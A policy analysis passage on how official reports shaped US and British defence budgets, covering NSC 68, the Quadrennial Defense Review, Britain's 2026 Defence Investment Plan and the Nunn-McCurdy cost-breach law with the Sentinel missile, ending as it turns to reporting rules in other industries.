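A group from the State and Defense Departments wrote the review, NSC 68, in about two months. Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan as head of the State Department's planning staff, led the group. NSC 68 is one of the best-known documents of the Cold War. Truman first received it on 7 April 1950 but did not make it official policy then, according to *NSC-68*, a chapter in the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*.

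The National Security Council's *NSC 68* described the Soviet threat as "of the same character" as in NSC 20/4 but more immediate, because the Soviet Union would be able to launch a heavy surprise atomic attack within four or five years. It estimated that the Soviet stockpile would reach about 200 bombs by mid-1954. It compared four courses: continuing as before, retreating into isolation, starting a preventive war, and rapidly building up the strength of the United States and its allies. It recommended the build-up.

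Some of the evidence was weaker than it looked. In a 1993 lecture that Drew reprints, Nitze said that the intelligence agencies had credited the Soviet Union with about 175 combat-ready divisions but later found that only a third were at full strength, a third were at half strength, and the rest had little more than a core of staff. Kennan also objected at the time that the drafters exaggerated the danger and treated a broad political contest as a mainly military one.

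The report contained no cost estimate, although the group that wrote it had made one. Nitze thought the build-up would need about $40 billion a year for four or five years, three times the existing budget. He discussed the figure with Leon Keyserling, the acting head of the president's economic advisers, who agreed that the economy could support it if the government raised taxes and controlled scarce materials. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the group to leave the figure out. Acheson thought the government should first decide on the right policy and then work out how to carry it out.

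There were also tactical reasons to omit cost figures, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense says might have endangered the report's acceptance, delayed it and started another fight among the services over shares of the budget. Johnson had promised Truman that he would hold the military budget to $13 billion, and in February he had told the services to plan on the same limit for fiscal 1952. He signed the report anyway. Nitze believed he did so because Acheson, the service secretaries and the Joint Chiefs had all endorsed it already. It would have been much harder to get his signature on a document that openly asked for $40 billion.

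The omission made the report easier to sign but also easier to put off. Gordon Gray, the Secretary of the Army, complained that it was incomplete without at least a rough idea of the size of the forces or the cost. Truman evidently agreed. On 12 April he sent it back to the National Security Council for a clearer account of the programmes and their costs, and added that existing programmes should continue in the meantime. Acheson and Nitze had given him a strong argument for a new policy but no costs, after Forrestal had failed with three priced budgets.

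For the next ten weeks there was little sign of a large increase. On 4 May Truman told reporters that the next military budget would be smaller than the current one. Three weeks later he said it was still under consideration, and he told his new budget director, Frederick Lawton, to keep questioning the programme, saying it was not as large as some people seemed to think. The committee working out the costs had until 1 August. On 7 June Johnson was still telling officials to assume that Truman would not approve much more than $13 billion a year.

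On 26 April the administration asked Congress for another $350 million for fiscal 1951, mostly for aircraft. That was less than 3% of the budget, and NSC 68 probably had less to do with the request than the timing suggests. In late March Eisenhower had told senators that the military needed perhaps $500 million more, and Representative Carl Vinson was pressing for an even larger addition. Johnson proposed the increase to head off this criticism.

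### What broke the ceiling

North Korea invaded South Korea on 24 June 1950, Washington time, 78 days after NSC 68 reached the president. Truman sent troops, and the Pentagon began preparing a request for about $10 billion more for defence and foreign military aid. On 1 August he asked Congress for $4 billion in military aid to other countries. In his letter (Truman Library, 1950), he gave the attack on Korea as the reason to speed up preparations throughout the non-communist world.

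The U.S. Congress' *Supplemental Appropriation Act, 1951* (1950) became law on 27 September. Three days later Truman approved NSC 68's conclusions but asked for more work on the costs. In November a massive Chinese counterattack drove back the American and allied forces in Korea. Truman approved a revised programme as NSC 68/4 on 14 December and declared a national emergency two days later.

| Budget for the US military | Amount |
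|---|---|
| Truman's request for fiscal 1950, January 1949 | $14.3 billion |
| Ceiling for fiscal 1951, July 1949 | $13 billion |
| Request for fiscal 1951, January 1950 | $13.1 billion |
| The same request after the April 1950 increase | $13.4 billion |
| Regular appropriation for fiscal 1951, August 1950 | $13.3 billion |
| Fiscal 1951 after approval of NSC 68/4, as given by Drew | $48.2 billion |

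The final figure is about 3.6 times the regular appropriation. The Vandenberg Coalition (2026), a foreign policy group, mainly credits NSC 68 with the change. It says the report reoriented American strategy for a generation, and that its central recommendation was to raise defence spending from roughly $13 billion a year to as much as $50 billion. NSC 68 recommended much higher spending but gave no such figures. Attributing them to the report makes its influence look more direct than it was, because it suggests that Truman approved in December the same sum he had seen in April.

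Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* (2000) makes the more careful claim that NSC 68 "set the stage", but acknowledges that it had not been formally approved or put into effect when the Korean War began. According to the official Pentagon history, NSC 68 probably would not have led to a major build-up by itself. Some limited increase would probably have happened without the war, according to the same history, but it is very unlikely that the president, Congress or the public would have supported rearmament on the scale NSC 68 implied.

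The timing suggests that the war caused the larger total. After receiving the report but before the war, Truman added $350 million, and he had other reasons for doing so. Within months of the invasion, he was asking for billions, though he had not yet approved the report's conclusions. The National Security Council's *NSC 68/4* (1950) gives the war as the reason for haste, saying that the invasion brought "a new urgency" and that the Chinese attack had created a new crisis. It moves the target date for the planned forces from 1954 to June 1952. Its costs were still provisional, and Truman approved it only as a "working guide" so that the departments could start at once.

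The Korean War does not explain everything the money bought, however. NSC 68/4 covered the defence of Europe, aid to allies, civil defence, stockpiles and intelligence. Its first estimates of forces assumed that the fighting in Korea would end within the fiscal year, so most of the planned growth was meant for a longer contest with the Soviet Union. The government could have paid for the war and planned to shrink the forces again afterwards, as it had after 1945. The programme it chose closely resembles what Nitze's group had recommended in April, so NSC 68 probably influenced the purpose of the build-up more than the decision to pay for one.

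NSC 68 may also have saved some time. Because Truman had asked for costs, Johnson told the services on 25 May to list their shortages and what they would need by 1954. The Joint Chiefs were therefore already working on force goals when the war started, and they sent them to Johnson on 17 July, a little over three weeks after the invasion. His staff priced them at about $27 billion for fiscal 1951. But the chiefs had not needed NSC 68 to identify these requirements, and they would have had something to send without it. The goals were close to those behind the $23 billion budget that Truman had rejected in 1948, and the official history suggests that the chiefs may have been updating an old plan.

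Benjamin Fordham, a political scientist, questions whether the outside threat fully explains the change. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about military spending and foreign aid, and officials within the administration disagreed about whether a balanced budget mattered more than foreign policy goals. On this view, different people might have responded to the same events with another policy, so historians need to consider who won the argument in Washington as well as what happened in Korea.

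Changes in personnel give this view some support. Nitze, who wanted a large build-up, had replaced Kennan, who thought the danger was exaggerated. Keyserling was willing to tell the president's advisers that the economy could support a military budget three times as large. Johnson, the strongest defender of the ceiling, left office on 19 September, eleven days before Truman approved NSC 68's conclusions. Marshall, who had declined to help Forrestal in 1948, succeeded Johnson and took part in approving NSC 68/4 in December 1950.

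But most of the people who favoured more spending were already in their posts in the spring, and they couldn't move Truman then. Marshall's change of position also suggests that the war altered opinions, not just the balance between factions. Domestic politics better explains how the government responded to the war. Truman could have limited the build-up to what Korea needed, and he hadn't raised the budget after an earlier alarm, the Soviet bomb. By the time he had to choose, the officials with a plan for general rearmament were in a stronger position than those who wanted to keep the ceiling, and NSC 68 gave them an agreed text to work from.

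## The Quadrennial Defense Review and the budget calendar

In 1948 the National Security Council adopted its policy statement, NSC 20/4, only after the armed services had priced the forces they wanted. Half a century later, Congress tried to put strategy before budgets by requiring the Defense Department to produce a Quadrennial Defense Review (QDR) every four years. Each QDR was a study of the country's defence strategy and of the forces and funds needed to carry it out. The department published five, in 1997, 2001, 2006, 2010 and 2014.

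Congress ordered the first review as a one-time exercise and made the reviews permanent in 1999. The law, as printed in the United States Code's *Quadrennial defense review* (2011), required the secretary of defense to plan for the next 20 years. The review had to set out a strategy, define the forces, weapons programmes and bases the strategy needed, and identify a budget that would let the military carry out every mission at "low-to-moderate" risk. It also had to identify any money needed beyond the department's existing plans. The review could therefore reveal a gap between the strategy and the president's budget, but the law didn't oblige the president to request the extra money or explain a decision not to.

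Under the 1999 law, the report was due by 30 September of a president's first year. The president's next budget request is due to Congress by the first Monday of the following February, for the fiscal year starting on 1 October. In late September the department is still reviewing the services' proposals for that request, which it settles about four months later. A report due in September could still change the request, although the services would have drafted their proposals without it.

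### The rushed review of 2001

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, studied the first review under the permanent law in *Quadrennial Defense Review* (2002). GAO reported that the staff of the Joint Chiefs had begun preparing in February 2000, but their work slowed or stopped a year later. The new secretary of defense, Donald Rumsfeld, wanted outside experts to conduct a series of strategic studies first. His office set up the review's seven study teams only in May 2001 and approved their instructions on 22 June. The teams' final results were due 19 days later, on 11 July.

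Some teams relied on earlier work based on the old strategy, or on informed opinion. The team studying bases needed to know how the forces would change, but the team studying the forces was working at the same time and gave it no information. Nobody had the job of preparing a budget plan for the whole department, although the law required one. Rumsfeld also had few senior colleagues to help him, because the Senate had confirmed none of his top managers except his deputy before 1 May.

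The department published the report on 30 September, 19 days after the terrorist attacks on New York and the Pentagon. Officials added references to the attacks to an existing draft and said the implications needed more study. The report announced a new strategy that relied less on planning for two large wars at once, but it left more than 30 issues to later studies and made few specific decisions about forces or weapons. GAO concluded that Congress had not received full information on everything the law required.

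Rumsfeld chose to start late, so the deadline was not solely to blame. GAO praised his close involvement, which helped the department agree on a new strategy. He later said the fiscal 2003 budget, sent to Congress the following February, reflected the review's goals for modernising the military. If so, the September deadline left time for the review to influence a budget, though it affected broad priorities more than the numbers of ships, aircraft or soldiers.

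### Three ways to move the date

GAO offered Congress three options. The table applies them to the presidential term that began in January 2005.

| Option | Report due | First full budget it could inform | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the existing date | 30 September 2005 | Fiscal 2007, sent to Congress in February 2006 | Too little time for analysis |
| Add four months | February 2006 | Fiscal 2007, prepared alongside the review | Still little time, and a rush to turn decisions on forces into budget figures |
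| Add 12 to 16 months | September 2006 to early 2007 | Fiscal 2008 | The review has no effect on the budget until the president's third year |
| Split the report in two | Strategy by 30 September 2005, forces during 2006 | Fiscal 2007 for priorities, fiscal 2008 for forces | Decisions on forces and major weapons wait until late in the second year |

Splitting the report in two would have fitted the budget cycle best. Officials would have had the strategy while they were reviewing the services' first proposals, and the detailed work on forces in time for the next round. A study by the National Defense University had also recommended the split. GAO warned that the department would have to give both halves equal priority.

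Congress chose a version of the four-month extension. Rumsfeld had asked for a delay into the second year and the House was willing to agree, but the Senate wanted the report no later than the president's budget. The Senate's date became law on 2 December 2002. The department had to submit the report in the year after the review, by the day the president submitted the budget. In a normal year this left a window of about five weeks from 1 January, by which time the department has already made most of its budget decisions.

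The new date suited Congress, which still had nearly eight months to act before the fiscal year began, but it was much worse for the department's decisions. The finished report would come too late to shape the budget request, so only the studies behind it could do so while both were in progress. Officials who write a strategy and a budget in the same months also know roughly how much money the president will request, and can choose a strategy to fit. The secretary has to defend both documents before Congress, which is a strong reason not to publish a strategy that shows the budget is too small.

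Congress tried to prevent this by changing the review's instructions. In October 2006 it said the recommendations did not have to comply with the president's budget, and in December 2011 it required them to be "fully independent" of that budget. The next review, in 2014, was the first under the 2011 requirement.

### The 2014 review and its ceilings

By then the law capped the department's spending. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2014 Quadrennial Defense Review (QDR) and Defense Strategy* (2014) explains that the Budget Control Act of 2011 reduced defence spending for ten years and made further automatic cuts, known as sequestration, possible. In January 2012 the department issued a new strategy designed to save $487 billion over ten years, but the strategy didn't account for the automatic cuts. In December 2013 Congress raised the limits for fiscal 2014 and 2015 only, so planners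 had firm totals for less than two of the 20 years the review covered.

The department released the review on 4 March 2014 with the budget, which was a month late. That day Buck McKeon, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, called it "clearly budget driven" and said he would require the department to rewrite it. A committee spokesman confirmed that no chairman had done this before, according to TheBlaze's *House Armed Services chairman rejects defense review for first time in history* (2014). AFCEA's *Quadrennial Defense Review Faces Scrutiny* lists McKeon's main complaints, which were that the review matched the president's funding level, didn't identify needs that the budget left unfunded, looked five years ahead instead of 20, and accepted too much risk.

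Christine Wormuth, the official in charge of strategy, denied that the department had failed to meet the law's requirements, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Rejects Congressional Claims QDR Ignores Legal Requirements*. At a hearing on 3 April, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *The 2014 Quadrennial Defense Review* (2014), she said the review was "strategy-driven" and had considered threats 20 years ahead. Admiral James Winnefeld, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, pointed out that the department had asked for more money than the legal limits allowed. He said that shrinking the strategy to fit those limits would have been the truly budget-driven choice.

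Both sides were partly right, because there were two budget ceilings. The review did not accept the lower one, set by Congress. Winnefeld told the committee what the military would lose if those limits stayed, including 50,000 to 60,000 soldiers, an extra squadron of F-35 fighters and all its KC-10 tanker aircraft. But the review did fit the higher ceiling, the president's request, and the 2011 amendment required the review to be independent of that request.

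The department made the strategy fit the budget mainly through its rating of risk. Winnefeld told the committee that when money falls and aims stay the same, planners must find better methods, obtain more money or accept more risk. He said the department was doing all three. He described the risk, which was higher than under the previous year's request, as "pushing very hard on the high edge of the moderate band". The law called for a budget plan at low-to-moderate risk, so a rating just above "moderate" would have meant admitting that the request was too small. Mac Thornberry, another Republican on the committee, asked whether this was a word game to satisfy the law. Winnefeld said it wasn't, but agreed that the terms for risk were poorly defined. The rating may have been honest, but Congress could not easily check it. The official study of Truman's $13 billion ceiling in 1949 had reached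 a similarly convenient conclusion.

McKeon's position was not entirely consistent. He objected to a review shaped by the budget, but he also complained at the hearing that the department should have presented the smaller force that the legal limits would buy. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, said that members would have criticised the department even more for doing that. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Wormuth said that the department also had only about half the usual time for the review, and that it had held 26 meetings of senior managers in three months on the review and the budget together.

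The National Defense Panel, an outside group, gave Congress the independent view that the department had not. Its *Ensuring a Strong U.S. Defense for the Future* (2014) called the Budget Control Act a serious strategic mistake and recommended a larger Navy and an Army of 490,000 active soldiers, at least 40,000 more than the department planned. The panel released its report on 31 July, 149 days after the review, although the law allowed three months. Its advice was also easier to dismiss because it didn't have to work within the spending ceiling. One former defence official called the panel "outsiders grading our homework" and said that many of its recommendations weren't practical.

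### Whether the reviews moved money

The best evidence on the reviews' effect is Cohen's *The History and Politics of Defense Reviews* (2018), a RAND study that draws on interviews with former officials. It found that budget cuts shaped the reviews far more than the reviews shaped budgets. Successive reviews gave the military more tasks while the forces shrank. The 1993 review, a forerunner of the QDR, planned for about 1,440 Air Force fighters to handle two regional wars. The 2014 review planned for 971 and added homeland defence and counterterrorism. Better aircraft explain some of the difference, but the number of tasks clearly didn't determine the size of the force.

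The reviews didn't change the services' budget shares much either. The Army, the Navy (whose budget includes the Marines) and the Air Force received roughly equal shares throughout the period, even when a strategy favoured one of them. The main exception was in the mid-2000s, when the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan raised the Army's share. Randy Forbes, who chaired the House subcommittee on sea power, complained about the equal shares in a letter before the 2014 review, according to CSBA's *On Eve Of 2014 QDR, Rep. Forbes Criticizes Previous Reviews' Results* (2014). The Air Force paid for Cohen's study and, like the Navy, stood to gain from a different division, but the budget figures are public. Spending within each service could still have changed a lot while the shares stayed roughly equal.

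Decisions on individual weapons were also mostly made outside the reviews. The 2001 review left the Army's Crusader artillery system in place, although it was a poor fit for a strategy of rapid deployment. Rumsfeld's department cancelled it the following May. In 2009 Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, ended production of the F-22 fighter and several other programmes before the 2010 review was properly under way. Some observers told Cohen that Gates did so partly because he knew the review was badly suited to such decisions.

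A review needs the agreement of people who can block it. In 2014 civilian officials wanted a much smaller Army, but its chief of staff, General Raymond Odierno, disputed their assumptions. Senior leaders worried that he would take the argument to Congress, and they backed down. The Defense Department did protect money for cyber capabilities, space and special forces, so the review may have influenced some allocations. But the department prepared the review and the budget together, so it is hard to tell which one led to those choices.

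Congress raised the spending limits in December 2013, shortly before the 2014 review. In the preceding months, officials had argued that the limits would "break" the existing strategy, using a separate internal study that no four-year schedule required. That study compared three levels of funding and ended while Congress was negotiating the limits, so it had a better chance of influencing them than the review did. Congress might have reached the same deal without the study, since the limits affected much more than defence strategy.

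Cohen also found that reviews mattered more when they came early in an administration and senior leaders took a personal interest. Many officials considered the 2012 strategy more influential than the 2010 and 2014 reviews. President Obama was directly involved in it and had the authority to change the budget request.

### From the review to the National Defense Strategy

By 2015 the review had few defenders. Michèle Flournoy, a former head of policy at the department, told the Senate that it had become a routine staff exercise that took thousands of hours and produced "a lovely coffee table book". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Thornberry, McKeon's successor as chairman, said the defence law for fiscal 2017 would abolish the review because it justified the budget and was not a strategy. Congress had already renamed it the Defense Strategy Review in 2014, and replaced it with the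 National Defense Strategy before the first review under the new name was due.

Winnefeld made the best case for keeping the review. He said it forced the department to think jointly and further ahead than its yearly budget work did, and that the planning was more valuable than the plan. That may be true, but the department could have planned without publishing a long report that tried to satisfy everyone. A shorter strategy can set priorities more clearly, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the secretary who writes it still works for the president who sets the budget. Cohen advised holding future reviews about a year into an administration, which would again put them close to the first full budget.

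### Britain's Defence Investment Plan

Britain had a similar problem in 2026, but its government delayed its spending plan until it had settled the funding. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 set out a ten-year vision for the armed forces and called for a Defence Investment Plan to show how the government would pay for it. Ministers promised the plan for autumn 2025, but it appeared on 30 June 2026, more than 12 months after the review, and covered four years instead of ten (Hill 2026, *In data*).

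The government set defence spending in its 2025 Spending Review before officials studied the forces' needs. John Healey, the defence secretary, said this work finished in January 2026 and confirmed the scale of the problem. *Defence secretary quits with damning letter to PM over spending plan*, by De Wolfe, quotes his complaint that the prime minister and the Treasury had failed to commit enough money since then. Healey received a final offer on Monday 8 June. According to *Defence secretary quits over armed forces funding*, a Press Association report by McKeon, Corbett and Wingate, the government wanted to publish the spending plan that Thursday with an extra £13.5 billion, and arguments over funding had caused the long delay.

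Healey resigned on the Thursday instead. He said in his letter, reprinted in LabourList's *John Healey resigns as Defence Secretary* (2026), that the forces needed money most urgently in the first two years but would get most of the increase later. His successor, Dan Jarvis, published the plan 19 days after the resignation. Jarvis told Parliament in *Defence Investment Plan* that the plan provided £298 billion over four years, £15 billion more than the 2025 settlement and £1.5 billion more than when he took the job. He had also moved £1 billion within the plan to reflect changes in how wars are fought. Other departments had to give up 1% of their capital budgets to help pay for the increase.

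The total rose by about 5% compared with the 2025 settlement. The assessment of needs was finished before the total was settled and probably contributed to the £13.5 billion, although the wars in Ukraine and Iran gave ministers other reasons to spend more. The last £1.5 billion is easier to explain, because no new assessment appeared between 11 and 30 June, but a defence secretary had resigned and made the shortfall public. That final increase was only about 0.5% of the plan.

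The delay did harm mainly because the need was immediate. If the four years run from April 2026 to March 2030, as Jarvis's figures suggest, nearly three months of the first year had passed when the plan came out. Companies and allies also had to wait to learn which equipment Britain would buy. If ministers had published on time in the autumn, companies and allies would have known sooner, but the plan would probably have lacked the extra £15 billion, and ministers might have had to revise it within months.

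## US weapons cost reports with an automatic consequence

A Quadrennial Defense Review could show that a strategy cost more than the president's budget allowed, but nobody had to act on the gap. The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 sets a stricter rule for individual weapons. Officials regularly compare the cost of each major weapons programme with an estimate fixed in advance. If the cost has risen too far, the secretary of defense must cancel the programme or formally justify keeping it.

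### Thresholds and deadlines

The law tests two figures. One is the whole cost of a programme, including development, divided by the number of units. The other counts only the cost of buying the units. Officials compare both with the programme's baseline, which is its approved cost estimate, after removing the effect of inflation. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* sets these limits:

| Type of breach | Rise over the current baseline | Rise over the original baseline |
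|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

Crossing either limit in a row counts as a breach.

The process begins with a quarterly report of unit costs, which each programme's manager sends to the head of acquisition in the Army, Navy or Air Force. If that official finds a breach, the department must notify Congress within 45 days of the end of the quarter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). A programme office that discovers or expects a breach mid-quarter must report it immediately, and the department must notify Congress within 45 days of that report.

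After a critical breach, the department must find the cause and estimate the cost of finishing the programme as planned, finishing a modified version, or pursuing an alternative. The secretary must then end the programme unless he or she certifies in writing that it is essential to national security and that no cheaper alternative would be acceptable. The secretary must also certify that the department's cost assessment office finds the new estimate reasonable, that the programme matters more than those whose funding will be cut to pay for it, and that its managers can control costs. The certification is due within 60 days, but under the U.S. Code the 60 days run from the date a formal cost report to Congress is due, so the process can take several months from the first notice.

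Even if a programme is certified, the secretary must restructure it to address the cause of the overrun and must withdraw its latest milestone approval, the formal permission to enter a stage such as full development. Until the programme receives a new approval, the department can sign new contracts or extend old ones only as far as the restructuring requires.

A late report can also hold up the work itself. Once a service has determined that a breach occurred, the U.S. Code bars it from committing money to the programme's major contracts if Congress hasn't received the required documents. The bar lifts only after Congress has had them for 30 days of continuous session. By contrast, a developer that files late in California risks only a fine.

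### Why the baseline gives the report force

Under Nunn-McCurdy, the programme ends if no one acts, so the people who want to spend more have to make the case, and a named official has to sign it. In 1948, by contrast, Truman could keep his ceiling on the military budget by simply not responding when Forrestal asked for more.

The report is also harder to dismiss because it compares a cost with a figure the department has already approved and contains no request to raise a limit. A reader can disagree with the military about threats and strategy and still see that a missile costs 37% more than promised. A report on AI could have the same advantage if it compared a model with an agreed capability limit and crossing that limit had a fixed consequence.

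The department can exceed the baseline after certifying the programme, so the baseline is weaker than a true ceiling. The department also sets the baseline itself, and officials who want a weapon have a reason to estimate its cost optimistically because a low figure makes approval easier. The law discourages this a little, because a low baseline makes a later breach more likely, but that breach may come years after the officials have changed jobs.

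### The Sentinel missile

The Air Force is developing the Sentinel nuclear missile to replace the Minuteman III, which is about 50 years old. The Department of Defense approved full development in September 2020, when the program was expected to cost about $78 billion, according to the department's later figures. On 18 January 2024 the Air Force notified Congress of a critical breach. Breaking Defense reported that the Air Force had found cost growth of 37%.

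| Estimate | Rise since September 2020 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, September 2020 | None | $78 billion |
| Critical threshold | 25% | $97 billion |
| Air Force finding, January 2024 | 37% | $107 billion |
| Modified programme, July 2024 | 81% | $141 billion |
| Programme without modification | About 105% | About $160 billion |

The totals for the threshold and the January finding are calculated from the percentages, assuming the number of missiles stayed the same. The last figure comes from Air Force Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026).

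The review ended on 8 July 2024, 172 days after the notice. It found that even a cheaper version of the programme would cost 81% more than planned, a much larger increase than the one that had triggered the review. Most of the growth was in the silos, the launch centres and the work of converting them from Minuteman to Sentinel.

William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, certified the programme. According to the Arms Control Association's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*, he said the cost assessment office had led a study of "four or five" alternatives, including keeping the Minuteman III until 2070 and putting missiles on road vehicles. Cancellation was probably never likely, because the government's 2022 nuclear policy already called for modernising the land-based missiles. LaPlante still withdrew the 2020 development approval and told the Air Force to restructure the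 programme.

The restructuring changed the design, and the Air Force now intends to build new silos instead of reusing the old Minuteman ones as it had planned. The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos* describes an official notice of 9 October 2026, in which the Air Force says it reconsidered its plans after LaPlante's decision of July 2024 and found that converting the old silos posed too much risk to cost and schedule. It may buy land for 120 of the new silos (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). Senior officers also reopened the requirements for the launch centres, starting with their size (Defense Daily, *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'*).

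This is much better evidence of influence than any of the AI reports has produced. The law required a dated decision after the breach, and the Air Force connected that decision to the new design in its own notice. Without the law, the Air Force might still have abandoned the old silos eventually, since converting them was proving slow and expensive. But it could have kept adding money each year and avoided a review of the whole programme.

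The review came 40 months into development, but early enough to affect the program because the Air Force was still designing the launch facilities. If it had already rebuilt half the silos, changing the design would have cost far more, and the same report would probably have had much less effect.

It is still uncertain whether the restructuring saves money. Modifying the programme cut its cost by about $19 billion, or 12%, on the 2024 estimates. But GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) describes $141 billion as a minimum and the actual cost as uncertain. In September 2026 General Dale White, who oversees the programme, told reporters, "I don't think we're anywhere near a number right now", but added that he was comfortable with what he had seen so far, according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead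 of 2027 initial flight testing* (2026).

By then, 26 months had passed since LaPlante withdrew the development approval. Officials expected to decide on a new one by the end of the year. The Air Force doesn't expect to finish its environmental review of the silo sites until spring 2028, so the department may set a new baseline before it decides where all the silos will go.

Engineers kept working after the program lost its approval, because the law restricts new contracts but leaves existing ones in force. They assembled an inert missile on a launch pad in 2026 and planned a first test flight for June 2027, nine months earlier than the date GAO had given in February. GAO warns that delays elsewhere in the program may require the Air Force to operate the Minuteman III until 2050, 14 years longer than planned.

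### The record across programmes

The Defense Department counted 24 breaches in the ten years from 2012, 12 significant and 12 critical. That is 2.4 a year, compared with about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997. Congress strengthened the law in May 2009, near the end of the earlier period, by making termination the default after a critical breach.

The Congressional Research Service doesn't say how many of the 12 critical breaches ended in termination, but in 2011 the department did cancel the Ground Mobile Radio, a radio for Army vehicles, after a critical breach. The department also ends troubled programmes for other reasons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) lists three programmes that the department had recently ended, cut back or considered cancelling: the Army's M-10 Booker combat vehicle, the Navy's Constellation frigate and OCX, a control system for GPS satellites.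 GAO attributes all three decisions to long delays in development.

OCX reflects poorly on certification. The program had a critical breach in 2016, and the department certified it to continue. In late 2025, after more than 13 years of development and over $7 billion, the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it.

The fall in breaches since the 1990s and 2000s is encouraging but doesn't prove that the law reduced cost growth. Much else changed between the two periods, and every major programme is subject to the law, so there is no similar group without it for comparison. *The Effect of the Nunn-McCurdy Amendment on Unit Cost Growth* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Spiers, 2010) puts the average cost growth of the major programmes of 2007 at 26% over their first estimates, or $295 billion altogether. By 2007 the law had existed for 25 years and clearly hadn't prevented large overruns,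 though they might have been larger without it.

A better test would look at the cost growth that programmes report near the thresholds. If many reported growth of 14% or 24% and very few reported 16% or 26%, managers would seem to be responding to the thresholds. They might have controlled costs to avoid a breach, which would be an anticipation effect, or they might have adjusted their estimates. Later audits of the same programmes could help to show which they had done.

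Some research suggests that the law acts after the most important mistake has been made. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2017 RAND study that compared Air Force programmes with extreme cost growth to those with the least. The extreme cases had typically received development approval too early. Withdrawing that approval, as LaPlante did with Sentinel, reverses the mistaken decision several years after it was made.

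Many reports come even later, after the decision to begin production, when fewer options remain. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) found that nearly 40% of the breaches it examined occurred after that decision. Among programmes that breached between 2012 and 2021, the share was more than half.

Some of those late breaches result from buying fewer units rather than from waste. Suppose a programme spends $10 billion on development and plans to buy 100 aircraft for $100 million each. The average cost is $200 million. If the government then decides it needs only 60, total spending falls by $4 billion, but the average rises by 33% to $267 million because the development cost is spread over fewer aircraft. That increase counts as a critical breach. GAO reported in 2011 that the Pentagon wanted relief from the full process in such cases, and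 the law now lets officials keep a programme's milestone approval in some of these cases.

### How officials can blunt the law

Resetting the baseline is the most direct way to avoid a breach. Before 2006, a programme that grew by 24% and then adopted the higher cost as its baseline could grow by another 24% without reaching the critical limit. After three rounds, it would cost 91% more than first planned. In 2006, Congress added limits based on the original estimate to stop this, so the same programme would now have a critical breach in the second round, when its total growth passed 50%.

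That protection weakens after a critical breach, because the department can then replace the original baseline as well. If Sentinel's new baseline is $141 billion, its cost could approach $176 billion, more than twice the 2020 estimate, before the next critical breach. Someone who read only the latest percentage would miss most of that growth. A new baseline still makes sense after a redesign, since comparisons with an abandoned plan would trigger a breach every quarter.

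A service that suspects a breach has some reason to delay by continuing to study the figures, because the ban on committing money begins only when the service determines that a breach has occurred. The department also issued no comprehensive set of its regular cost reports for fiscal 2024, which officials attributed to a budget request without the usual multi-year plan. The most recent set available for GAO's July 2026 assessment was from December 2023. Reports can also be uninformative. The Congressional Research Service found that some explained a breach simply by saying that costs had grown.

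The department can also keep a programme outside the law by using the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route whose projects Congress excluded from the definition of a major programme. The department increasingly uses this route, and GAO reviewed 23 of the most expensive projects on it, with a combined cost of at least $49 billion. Speed is a legitimate reason to use the route, but the exclusion may explain some of the fall in breaches in the later years of the count. Congress did, however, order similar cost reports and reviews for secret programmes in December 2024.

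Operating costs are a much larger omission from Nunn-McCurdy. They make up about 70% of a weapon's lifetime cost, according to GAO. A designer could therefore avoid a breach by choosing a cheaper part that costs more to maintain. A separate law required the department to report on growth in operating costs until Congress removed that duty in the defence act for fiscal 2026.

The most serious weakness is that the department certifies its own programmes. POGO's *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from a watchdog group, criticises the secretary's broad authority to certify programmes after a critical breach. The people buying major weapons can judge most of them "essential to the national security", as the test requires. In 2025 Congress also loosened the comparison with alternatives. According to PolicyRisk's *Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold*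 (2026), the secretary no longer has to consult the military's joint requirements council or judge the alternatives against a formal joint requirement. That could make it easier to choose a cheaper weapon that does slightly less, but it also leaves more to the secretary's judgement.

Congress can still refuse to fund a certified programme, but the notice often comes too late for it to do much, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016).

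The law is useful even when certification is routine, because the department must do more than sign the certificate to keep a programme. It must also investigate the overrun, compare alternatives and normally obtain a new approval. Sentinel's managers had to justify its silos and launch centres again, even though few people expected the government to give up the missile.

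## Measured effects of compulsory reporting in other industries

Reporting rules in other industries often cover some organisations but not similar ones, so researchers can estimate the rules' effects by comparing the two groups. The Nunn-McCurdy Act, by contrast, covers every major US weapons programme.

Economists usually estimate the effect of a reporting law with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a new law makes some factories publish their accident figures, and their average falls from 10 accidents a year to 7. Over the same period, the average at similar factories not covered by the law falls from 8 to 7. This suggests that the reporting factories would have had 1 fewer accident a year even without the law, perhaps because of safer machinery. The estimated effect of the law is therefore 2 fewer accidents a year, a 20% reduction.

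The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers can't observe that, so they check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts before the law began. Even if the groups did, a later event might have affected one more than the other.

### Power plants

Since 2011, the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has required American facilities that emit at least 25,000 tons of greenhouse gases a year to report their emissions annually. The program doesn't limit emissions, but the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures in an online tool where anyone can look up and compare facilities.

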